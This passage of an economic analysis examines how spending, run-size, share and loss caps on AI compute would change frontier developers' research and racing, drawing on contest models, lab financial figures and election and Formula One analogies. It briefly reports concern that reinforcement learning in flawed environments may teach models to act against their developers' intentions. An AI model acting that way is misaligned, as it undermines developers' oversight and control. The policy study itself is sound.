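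Other work doesn't settle the question. In a post quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which predates this study, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate and argued from other parts of the economy, where complements are common. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) starts by assuming η = 1 between compute and scientists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiments, training compute and data as possible bottlenecks.

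What the elasticity means depends on which compute a rule limits. Whitfill and Wu's estimates apply to a limit on all research compute, because it would restrict experiments directly. A limit on the size of each run would leave the total amount of experimentation unrestricted. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, it would also make research cheaper, because a near-frontier experiment costs less when the frontier is smaller. If final runs and research combine in Cobb-Douglas form, developers would keep their research budgets the same and get more research for the money.

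Research labour is becoming partly a form of compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, once AI can replace human researchers, a lab's labour consists of its staff plus the AI copies it can run. A developer facing a run-size cap could then do more research by running more copies, but a cap on total compute would also limit the number of copies.

Spending more on human researchers does not necessarily produce more research. Few people have experience training frontier models, and others need years to learn. If both developers respond to a cap by bidding for the same staff, part of the redirected money will go into higher pay. Total spending would then fall less than the pace of research.

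### How much compute a new algorithm needs

Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same compute, so algorithms research is an obvious use for money that a cap prevents developers from spending on compute. How much compute this research can replace depends on whether researchers can develop better algorithms without large training runs.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the computing speed of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single eight-chip machine. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations.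 These were mostly faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to check that the results would be as good, although some needed many chips to test.

Barnett found that capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of these innovations, as would limiting hardware to eight H100 chips. GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $2,250 at the price of $225 million per 10^26 FLOP. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

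The finding is stronger for a cap on run size than for a cap on a research group's total compute, because Barnett counted all of a paper's experiments together, and a cap on each run would still let researchers run any number of small ones. Researchers short of compute would also use it more sparingly, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments early.

But the data include only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in a large model. They also count all innovations equally, so the half that a strict cap allows could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* calls this a central question in the debate over how fast AI could improve itself. If the most important advances show their value only at large scale, a cap on run size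 would hold back research as well as training.

The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that used a significant amount. If that continues, a typical innovation in this group will need about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP could then restrict algorithmic research. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would barely affect that research, and developers would still have good reasons to fund it.

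### Capability that pretraining loss doesn't capture

If a rule limits only pretraining, developers can spend the money on reinforcement learning instead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about Jakub Pachocki's proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The table uses his figures for OpenAI's models as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

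| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than GPT-4o but scores only 10 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The pattern is similar but smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

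*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that scores on its own, similar index rose about 14 points a year for reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

These comparisons show that developers had a productive alternative to lower loss. They don't give the elasticity of substitution, because the scores don't include prices. If reinforcement learning works better on a model with stronger pretraining, the two are partly complements, and a limit on loss would eventually reduce what reinforcement learning can achieve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are unsure how much further progress depends on better pretraining. They find it plausible that existing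 pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning and similar methods to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

The figures in the table also come from a period when pretraining was improving slowly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A limit adopted now would therefore prevent more pretraining progress than one adopted in 2024 would have, and developers would need larger gains from reinforcement learning to compensate.

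Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push development toward reinforcement learning, and considers this dangerous because that stage may be more likely to teach a model to act against its developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that a model practises and is scored on. It also reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Moving spending to reinforcement learning could therefore make AI development riskier even if total spending stayed the same.

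The objection applies much more to a limit on loss than to a limit on FLOP. If a hard cap counted the operations in reinforcement learning, as California's threshold does, developers could not get around it by moving compute to that stage. Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure and add others, including the capability of the finished model. Larsen and colleagues also support a loss limit despite its gaps, and would like to add limits on algorithmic research.

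Under a cap that might later be relaxed, a developer can store up better algorithms and use them all at once when the limit rises. Research is then valuable beyond the current contest, so a developer may spend more on it than the one-round formula predicts. The Cobb-Douglas result, in which other spending stays the same, would then be an underestimate.

### Share caps and purchases of chips

Under a share cap, much of the redirected compute goes to serving customers instead of developing better models. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a company that cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. The next table applies their percentages to a compute budget of $10 billion.

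| Use of compute | Before ($ billion) | After ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Serving customers | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Other research | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Idle | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The amounts do not add up to exactly $10 billion because the percentages are rounded. Spending on capabilities research falls by 70 percent, while the company buys or rents as many chips as before.

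In the short run, total spending would hold steady even if customers didn't want the extra service, because a developer owes rent on the chips it has already leased. It is less certain that those chips can do the new work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research and customers. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

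The amount could be large. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If developers simultaneously shifted much of such compute to serving customers, prices would have to fall.

In the example, the company has 2.7 times as much compute for customers. Suppose it sells all of it and demand rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. The price then falls by 63 percent and revenue doesn't change, so the company has no reason to renew leases for the extra capacity. If demand rises by 2 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, the price falls by 39 percent and revenue rises by 64 percent. Whether that pays for the extra $3.2 billion of compute depends on how profitable the service already was. Total spending is therefore likely to stay level for as long as existing leases last, and after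 that it depends on demand.

Research would slow by a smaller percentage than the cut in its compute. In Gan's baseline model, the pace of capabilities research varies with the square root of compute, so a 70 percent cut in compute reduces the pace by 45 percent. Developers could recover some of this by hiring, since a share cap limits compute but not salaries. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, which is 2.58 in one of Whitfill and Wu's two versions and about zero in the other.

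A rule that covers only one country may also move some spending to other countries. Domestic spending would then fall by more than world spending, so forecasters should state which of the two they are predicting.

Chip purchases are a poor measure of whether a share cap is working. In Larsen and Dean's example, a regulator that watched only those purchases would see no change, even though capabilities research had lost 70 percent of its compute.

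## An estimate in dollars, checked against race models and real spending limits

The contest formula predicts spending from the prize, but outsiders can observe only the spending. Running the formula backwards gives the prize that would justify it. For n identical developers that can spend any amount,

v = n²e* / ((n − 1)r)

The estimate below applies a hard cap to three frontier developers in 2026. Its results come from the contest model unless a source is named. With three developers and r = 1, the prize is 4.5 times what each one spends.

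### What three developers spend, and the prize it implies

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to testimony by Greg Brockman that Quartz (2026) reported. If R&D uses half of the compute, as it did in 2025, OpenAI will spend $25 billion on R&D compute in 2026.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By the third quarter it was spending at a rate of just under $40 billion a year. If that rate held through December, the total for 2026 would be about $29 billion. Research would account for about $15 billion of that if its share were half, which is a guess based on OpenAI. Research took at least 73 percent at the lab whose accounts Gan cites, and a 73 percent share would raise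 the figure to $21 billion.

Google DeepMind's spending is harder to estimate because its compute is part of Google's. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 and guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half. That is close to OpenAI's 1.7 million, so $20 billion is a reasonable assumption, but only an assumption, for DeepMind's spending on research compute in 2026.

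The average of the three figures is $20 billion. If the developers were identical, the implied prize would be $90 billion with r = 1 and $180 billion with r = 0.5. Each developer would win a third of the time, so the $90 billion prize would be worth an expected $30 billion to each, for a net gain of $10 billion.

A $90 billion prize is more than either independent company takes in each year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The prize must therefore include profits from later years, or the companies are spending more than the contest justifies. It's impossible to tell which from their accounts alone, because investing in a valuable lead and overspending both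 produce losses now.

The three don't spend the same amount, however. With r = 1 and total spending S, a developer that spends eᵢ must have a prize of

vᵢ = S² / (S − eᵢ)

For S = $60 billion, this gives a prize of $103 billion for OpenAI, $90 billion for DeepMind and $80 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI spends 67 percent more than Anthropic, but a prize only 29 percent larger is enough to explain the difference.

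### A cap of $16 billion

Suppose a law limits each developer to $16 billion a year for the clusters it uses in research, 20 percent below the current average. What a developer can buy under the limit depends on how suppliers sell capacity. A developer that leases one site at a time can get close to $16 billion, since the sites that Anthropic took through Fluidstack would cost between $1.4 billion and $3.7 billion a year each. If capacity comes only in doublings, as it did in successive phases at Abilene and Colossus 2, the available spending levels are $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion.

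When investment comes in doublings, three identical developers all choose $20 billion if e* is between $16.7 billion and $26.7 billion. With r = 1, this means a prize between $75 billion and $120 billion. The three prizes inferred above are all in that range, so OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would all choose $20 billion even though their prizes differ. The cap then lowers each developer's spending to $10 billion.

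If the three developers can spend any amount, each spends exactly $16 billion. OpenAI's research compute falls by 36 percent and DeepMind's by 20 percent. Anthropic's rises by 7 percent, because its rivals now spend less and it has more to gain from keeping up. Every developer's expected net payoff rises. Anthropic's increases from $5 billion to $10.7 billion, and OpenAI's increases slightly, from $17.9 billion to $18.3 billion.

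An estimate of the effect on all research spending must also include staff, data and other inputs. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on R&D in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Its R&D compute that year cost roughly $9 billion, or about half. Applying the same proportion to all three developers gives average R&D spending of $40 billion each, including $20 billion for compute. Counting the other inputs doubles the implied prize but doesn't change the cut in compute.

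The table shows the change in the three developers' combined spending. It uses a constant elasticity of substitution between compute and other inputs, set at 0.5 for weak substitution and 2 for strong. The results for unequal prizes come from solving the three developers' conditions together numerically.

| Sizes on sale | Prizes | Research compute | All research spending, weak substitution | All research spending, strong substitution |
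|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | Equal | −20% | −14% | −6% |
| Any size | Unequal | −20% | −13% | −5% |
| Doublings only | Equal | −50% | −36% | −14% |
| Doublings only | Unequal | −50% | −36% | −14% |

Prize differences this small hardly affect the total. The available sizes matter most for research compute, where the cut can be 20 percent or 50 percent depending on them. For all research spending, substitution matters about as much as the sizes do. Developers have been able to lease capacity site by site, so the rows that assume they can buy any size are the better forecast. The largest uncertainty in those rows is the unknown elasticity.

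A fourth company could offset part of the cut. When the other three companies spend $60 billion together, a company with a prize below $60 billion does best to stay out. Under the cap, the three spend $48 billion, and a company with a prize of $55 billion would enter and spend about $3.4 billion on research compute. Combined spending would then fall by 14 percent instead of 20 percent.

### The same cap in later years

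A cap fixed in dollars becomes stricter as developers' uncapped spending grows. OpenAI's compute spending is set to roughly triple, from $16 billion in 2025 to a planned $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, and is on course for about four times as much in 2026. If each developer's uncapped research spending tripled again, to $60 billion in 2027, the $16 billion cap would cut it by 73 percent.

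Longer-term plans imply slower growth. Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026) reports a target that requires spending to grow about 45 percent a year from $50 billion in 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest cloud companies' capital spending has been growing about 70 percent a year. The next table applies both rates to research compute, in billions of dollars per developer, assuming developers can buy compute in any amount.

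| Year | Without a cap, 45% growth | Cut from a $16 billion cap | Without a cap, 70% growth | Cut from a $16 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% |
| 2027 | 29 | 45% | 34 | 53% |
| 2028 | 42 | 62% | 58 | 72% |
| 2029 | 61 | 74% | 98 | 84% |
| 2030 | 88 | 82% | 167 | 90% |

In 2026, the size of the cut depends on whether training investment comes in doublings or can be any size. One year of growth in what developers would spend without a cap changes the cut by about as much, and by 2028 this growth matters more than any other input. A forecaster predicting a cap's effect three years after it starts should therefore focus mostly on estimating what developers would have spent without it.

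These cuts are in dollars, and a dollar buys more compute each year. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective annually. At that rate, $16 billion would buy nearly three times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026. Developers could keep training larger models under the cap, but each new model would fall further behind what they could have built without the cap.

The growing gap also makes breaking the limit more tempting. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, in which two countries agree to pause frontier development while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. After 24 months, with more chips, it would need only 5.7 months. This leaves the other side less time to respond, so deterring a breach takes more monitoring as the pause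 goes on. In the paper's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the price makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the countries do. A cap on spending would slow that growth, because under a fixed budget compute grows only as chips get cheaper. But the cap would have to cover every chip a country could use in secret, including those used to serve customers.

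### How much of the spending is excessive

In the contest formula, the prize is fixed and spending only decides who gets it, so every dollar is a loss to the developers as a group. The BIS model in *The AI investment race* gives a less pessimistic result because investment also produces something of value. Firms in the model borrow and take stakes in one another to commit money early. They still invest too much, by a factor of about 1.5 in the baseline and up to about three.

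These factors can be used to judge the $16 billion cap. If sector-wide overinvestment applied equally to research compute, the efficient level in 2026 would be two-thirds of $20 billion, or about $13 billion, and the cap would allow too much spending. With 45 percent annual growth, the efficient level would rise to $19 billion in 2027, and the cap would be too strict. With a factor of three, the cap would not become too strict until 2029. Efficiency here means only what the technology earns relative to its cost, so a regulator worried about catastrophic risk might want a lower limit.

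According to BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), the five largest cloud companies are set to invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2025 and 2026. The report uses the model to compare a scenario in which AI earns its full expected revenue with one in which productivity falls by half and some financing deals collapse. In the second scenario, the sector's revenue minus its investment and debt costs can turn negative as the total invested by 2030 rises. Firms that have to sell AI hardware in a bust get low prices because it is specialized, and the losses grow with their debt.

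The deals used to calibrate the model include purchase commitments that last several years, so a developer bound by them can't cut its spending to $16 billion as soon as a cap takes effect. The BIS results can't be used to test the nearest-level rule because they concern total investment and involve neither a legal cap nor fixed cluster sizes.

### A race measured in months

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the pace of development instead of its cost. Each of three labs chooses a share of its compute to put into capabilities research and keeps to it until it reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that gets there earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan sets this effect so that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Faster research also raises the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out what every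 lab has at stake.

Labs acting together would accept one more month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.25 percentage points. A lab racing on its own would require a reduction of 8.3 points, partly because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but mostly because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

Racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capabilities research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximized their joint payoff would lower the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

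Of these figures, only those for the common rule are results of the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose a 50 percent share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for labs to go this fast, but it can't confirm that competition makes them do so. The fit fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent or the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of competition then leads labs to choose a 50 percent share.

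Labs in the model can choose any share, so there are no steps. Their total compute doubles every six months whatever they do, so the common rule works like a share cap with a fixed total, and no lab can get more research compute by buying chips for other uses. The model doesn't include a cap in dollars, but the effect of one can be estimated from its equation for research speed, which again varies with the square root of research compute. A 20 percent cut in research compute, with growth continuing as before, lengthens the 18 months to only about 19.3. Gan's own figure for a 50 percent cut is 22.1 months.

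A fixed budget has a larger effect because it also stops most of the growth. If the cap starts 20 percent below uncapped spending and each dollar then buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, the same equation gives a period of about 29 months. The initial 20 percent cut accounts for little more than one of the 11 months of delay.

Gan also considers restraint by a single lab. If one lab cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it applied to every lab. If the lab instead cuts its share to 5 or 10 percent, it achieves 28 or 30 percent, respectively, of the reduction that would follow if every lab did the same.

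In the contest formula, as in Gan's example, one developer's restraint reduces total spending by less than a third as much as a common rule would. If the $16 billion cap covers only one of three identical developers, that developer cuts its spending by $4 billion, but the other two each raise theirs from $20 billion to about $20.8 billion. The total falls by $2.5 billion, or 21 percent of the $12 billion cut from a common cap. The reasons differ between the two models, since rivals speed up in the contest formula but slow down in Gan's example.

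### When firms slow down without a cap

The contest formula assumes that developers always spend up to a cap set below e*. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why they might voluntarily stay below it. In the model, two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's grows, but advancing together raises both profits.

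If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a joint pause. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for tied firms to advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The comparison behind these results can be put in numbers. Let a be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race side by side at full speed. Keeping pace with safety means growing at ga instead. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing to both firms when the effective yearly risk from racing is at least

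(1 − g)·a

If racing makes profits grow 30 percent a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the firms jointly prefer to pace when racing carries an effective risk of at least 15 percent a year. Even then, an individual firm may want to race ahead of a rival that pauses, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this temptation grows if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them.

The model includes no prices and no direct cost of development. A cap would help these firms by lowering the risk of disaster, whereas in the contest formula it helps them by saving money. Steps also make no difference in the model, because a firm can change speed at any time. Even a firm that could only race or pause could reach any average speed between the two by alternating. Cluster purchases are less flexible, because a developer that has signed a five-year lease can't pause its payments.

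In the intermediate case, where racing and pacing are both stable, a temporary cap could move the firms from racing to pacing, and they might continue to pace after it expires. This is an inference from the model, and Fudenberg and Koh don't analyze such a policy. The contest formula for identical developers gives only one outcome, so it predicts that spending returns to its old level as soon as a cap ends.

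Lower spending may not mean lower risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of advanced AI, but raises the risk of disaster on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. By the same logic, a cap that reduces firms' resources delays arrival but could raise or lower risk, since developers may cut back on safety.

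One race model, the anonymous draft *The Power Game* (2026), does have steps, because its two labs choose training levels from a finite list. If the smallest level above zero costs too much, neither lab trains at all. *The Power Game* dismisses this result as an artifact of a coarse list. That is correct for a computer simulation, but if the list describes the clusters that suppliers really sell, the result is a prediction. The same prediction follows from Klunover and Morgan's theorem when the upper neighbour costs more than half the prize.

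The draft also treats the supply of compute as fixed in the short run, so more spending raises rents instead of producing more chips. A dollar cap would lower rents. Suppose three developers spend $60 billion on research, and other users spend $40 billion on the same stock of chips whatever the price. The developers get 60 percent of the compute. If a cap lowers their spending to $48 billion, they get 54.5 percent. Their spending falls by 20 percent but their compute by only 9 percent, because the price drops by 12 percent. While chips are scarce, a spending cap therefore reduces research compute by a smaller percentage than it reduces spending.

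### Limits on campaign spending and racing teams

No country has capped AI spending, but many limit what candidates may spend on elections, which are also contests. Alexander Fouirnaies examined British limits in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2021), using records for more than 70,000 parliamentary candidates between 1885 and 2019. Parliament changed the formula for the limits several times, and some changes affected only certain constituencies. Comparing those constituencies with the rest separates the effect of the limit from national trends.

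When the limit went up, candidates spent more, mainly on advertising. The limits were therefore holding spending down, as a cap below e* should. With the higher limit, fewer candidates ran, elections became less competitive, and incumbents gained a larger advantage.

Brazil introduced spending limits for mayoral elections in 2016. In most towns, the limit was 70 percent of the highest amount any candidate spent there in 2012, but where that amount was low, a fixed minimum limit applied instead. Avis, Ferraz, Finan and Varjão (2022), in *Money and Politics*, compared towns just above and below the point where the rule switched. Stricter limits drew in more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made the sitting mayor less likely to win again. The researchers explain these results with a contest model in which candidates decide whether to enter.

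The results from both countries support the warning about a fourth developer. A cap reduces what the leaders spend but also makes it cheaper to compete with them, so a forecast based only on current rivals will overstate the cut in spending. This effect is probably weaker in AI, because a new frontier developer needs chips, experienced researchers and several years, while a new candidate can enter an election with a few volunteers. The election results are also of little use for predicting the effect of large investment steps, because a campaign can increase its spending by as little as the price of one leaflet.

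Formula One is closer to AI in its technology. Since 2021 its governing body, the FIA, has limited what each team may spend on its cars, starting at $145 million a year. The limit leaves out drivers' pay, the three highest-paid staff and marketing, so teams with money left over can still compete for talent. Red Bull exceeded the first year's limit by 1.6 percent. The FIA fined it $7 million and cut its aerodynamic testing time by 10 percent, a penalty that a rich team can't simply pay.

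There is no good estimate of how the Formula One cap affected total spending. It applied to every team at once, so there is no unaffected team to compare against. It also took effect during the pandemic and shortly before a major change in the technical rules, both of which could also have changed spending. The case is more useful for showing that a regulator can audit a spending limit to within a few percent when there are few competitors and each wants the others checked.

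### What laboratory contests do to the estimate

In laboratory experiments, people usually spend more than the contest formula predicts. Participants typically receive some money, decide how much of it to spend on a chance at a prize, and repeat this over many rounds. Roman Sheremeta's survey *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reports median overspending of 72 percent across 30 such studies. Individual choices also vary widely, even though the formula predicts that identical players spend the same.

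If developers overspend by the same proportion, their spending of $20 billion each implies a monetary prize of $52 billion rather than $90 billion. Together the three would spend $60 billion, more than the prize is worth, and each would expect to lose about $2.6 billion. With a cap of $16 billion per developer, each would instead expect a profit of $1.4 billion.

Overspending need not change the predicted cut. One explanation for it is that people enjoy winning. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, about 40 percent of participants spent money even when the prize was worth nothing. A founder who wants to be the first to build superintelligence might have a similar motive. This motive effectively adds to the prize, so a prize inferred from spending already includes it. If so, the cap would still reduce research compute by 20 percent.

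Observed spending is a safer starting point here than a prize estimated from profits. Even an analyst who correctly valued the prize at $52 billion would calculate an e* of $11.6 billion and wrongly conclude that a $16 billion cap had no effect, when all three developers were spending more than $16 billion on average.

Another explanation is that people make mistakes, and this does change the estimate. Suppose developers' spending is spread evenly between $12 billion and $28 billion, with an average of $20 billion. A cap of $24 billion would still lower the average by about $0.5 billion because it limits the highest spenders, even if nobody else adjusts. Mistakes also weaken the prediction for clusters that come in steps. In the opening example, the larger cluster is better by only $58 million on a $1.5 billion purchase, so developers that misjudge their chances even slightly could choose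 either size.

Most participants in these experiments are students playing for small sums. A company may overspend less than they do because it has analysts, a board and lenders to restrain it. But it also has fewer chances to learn from overspending, since students can adjust in the next round while a frontier developer orders a new generation of clusters only every year or two. The 72 percent figure is therefore a reason to doubt the implied prize, but it shouldn't be used to adjust it.
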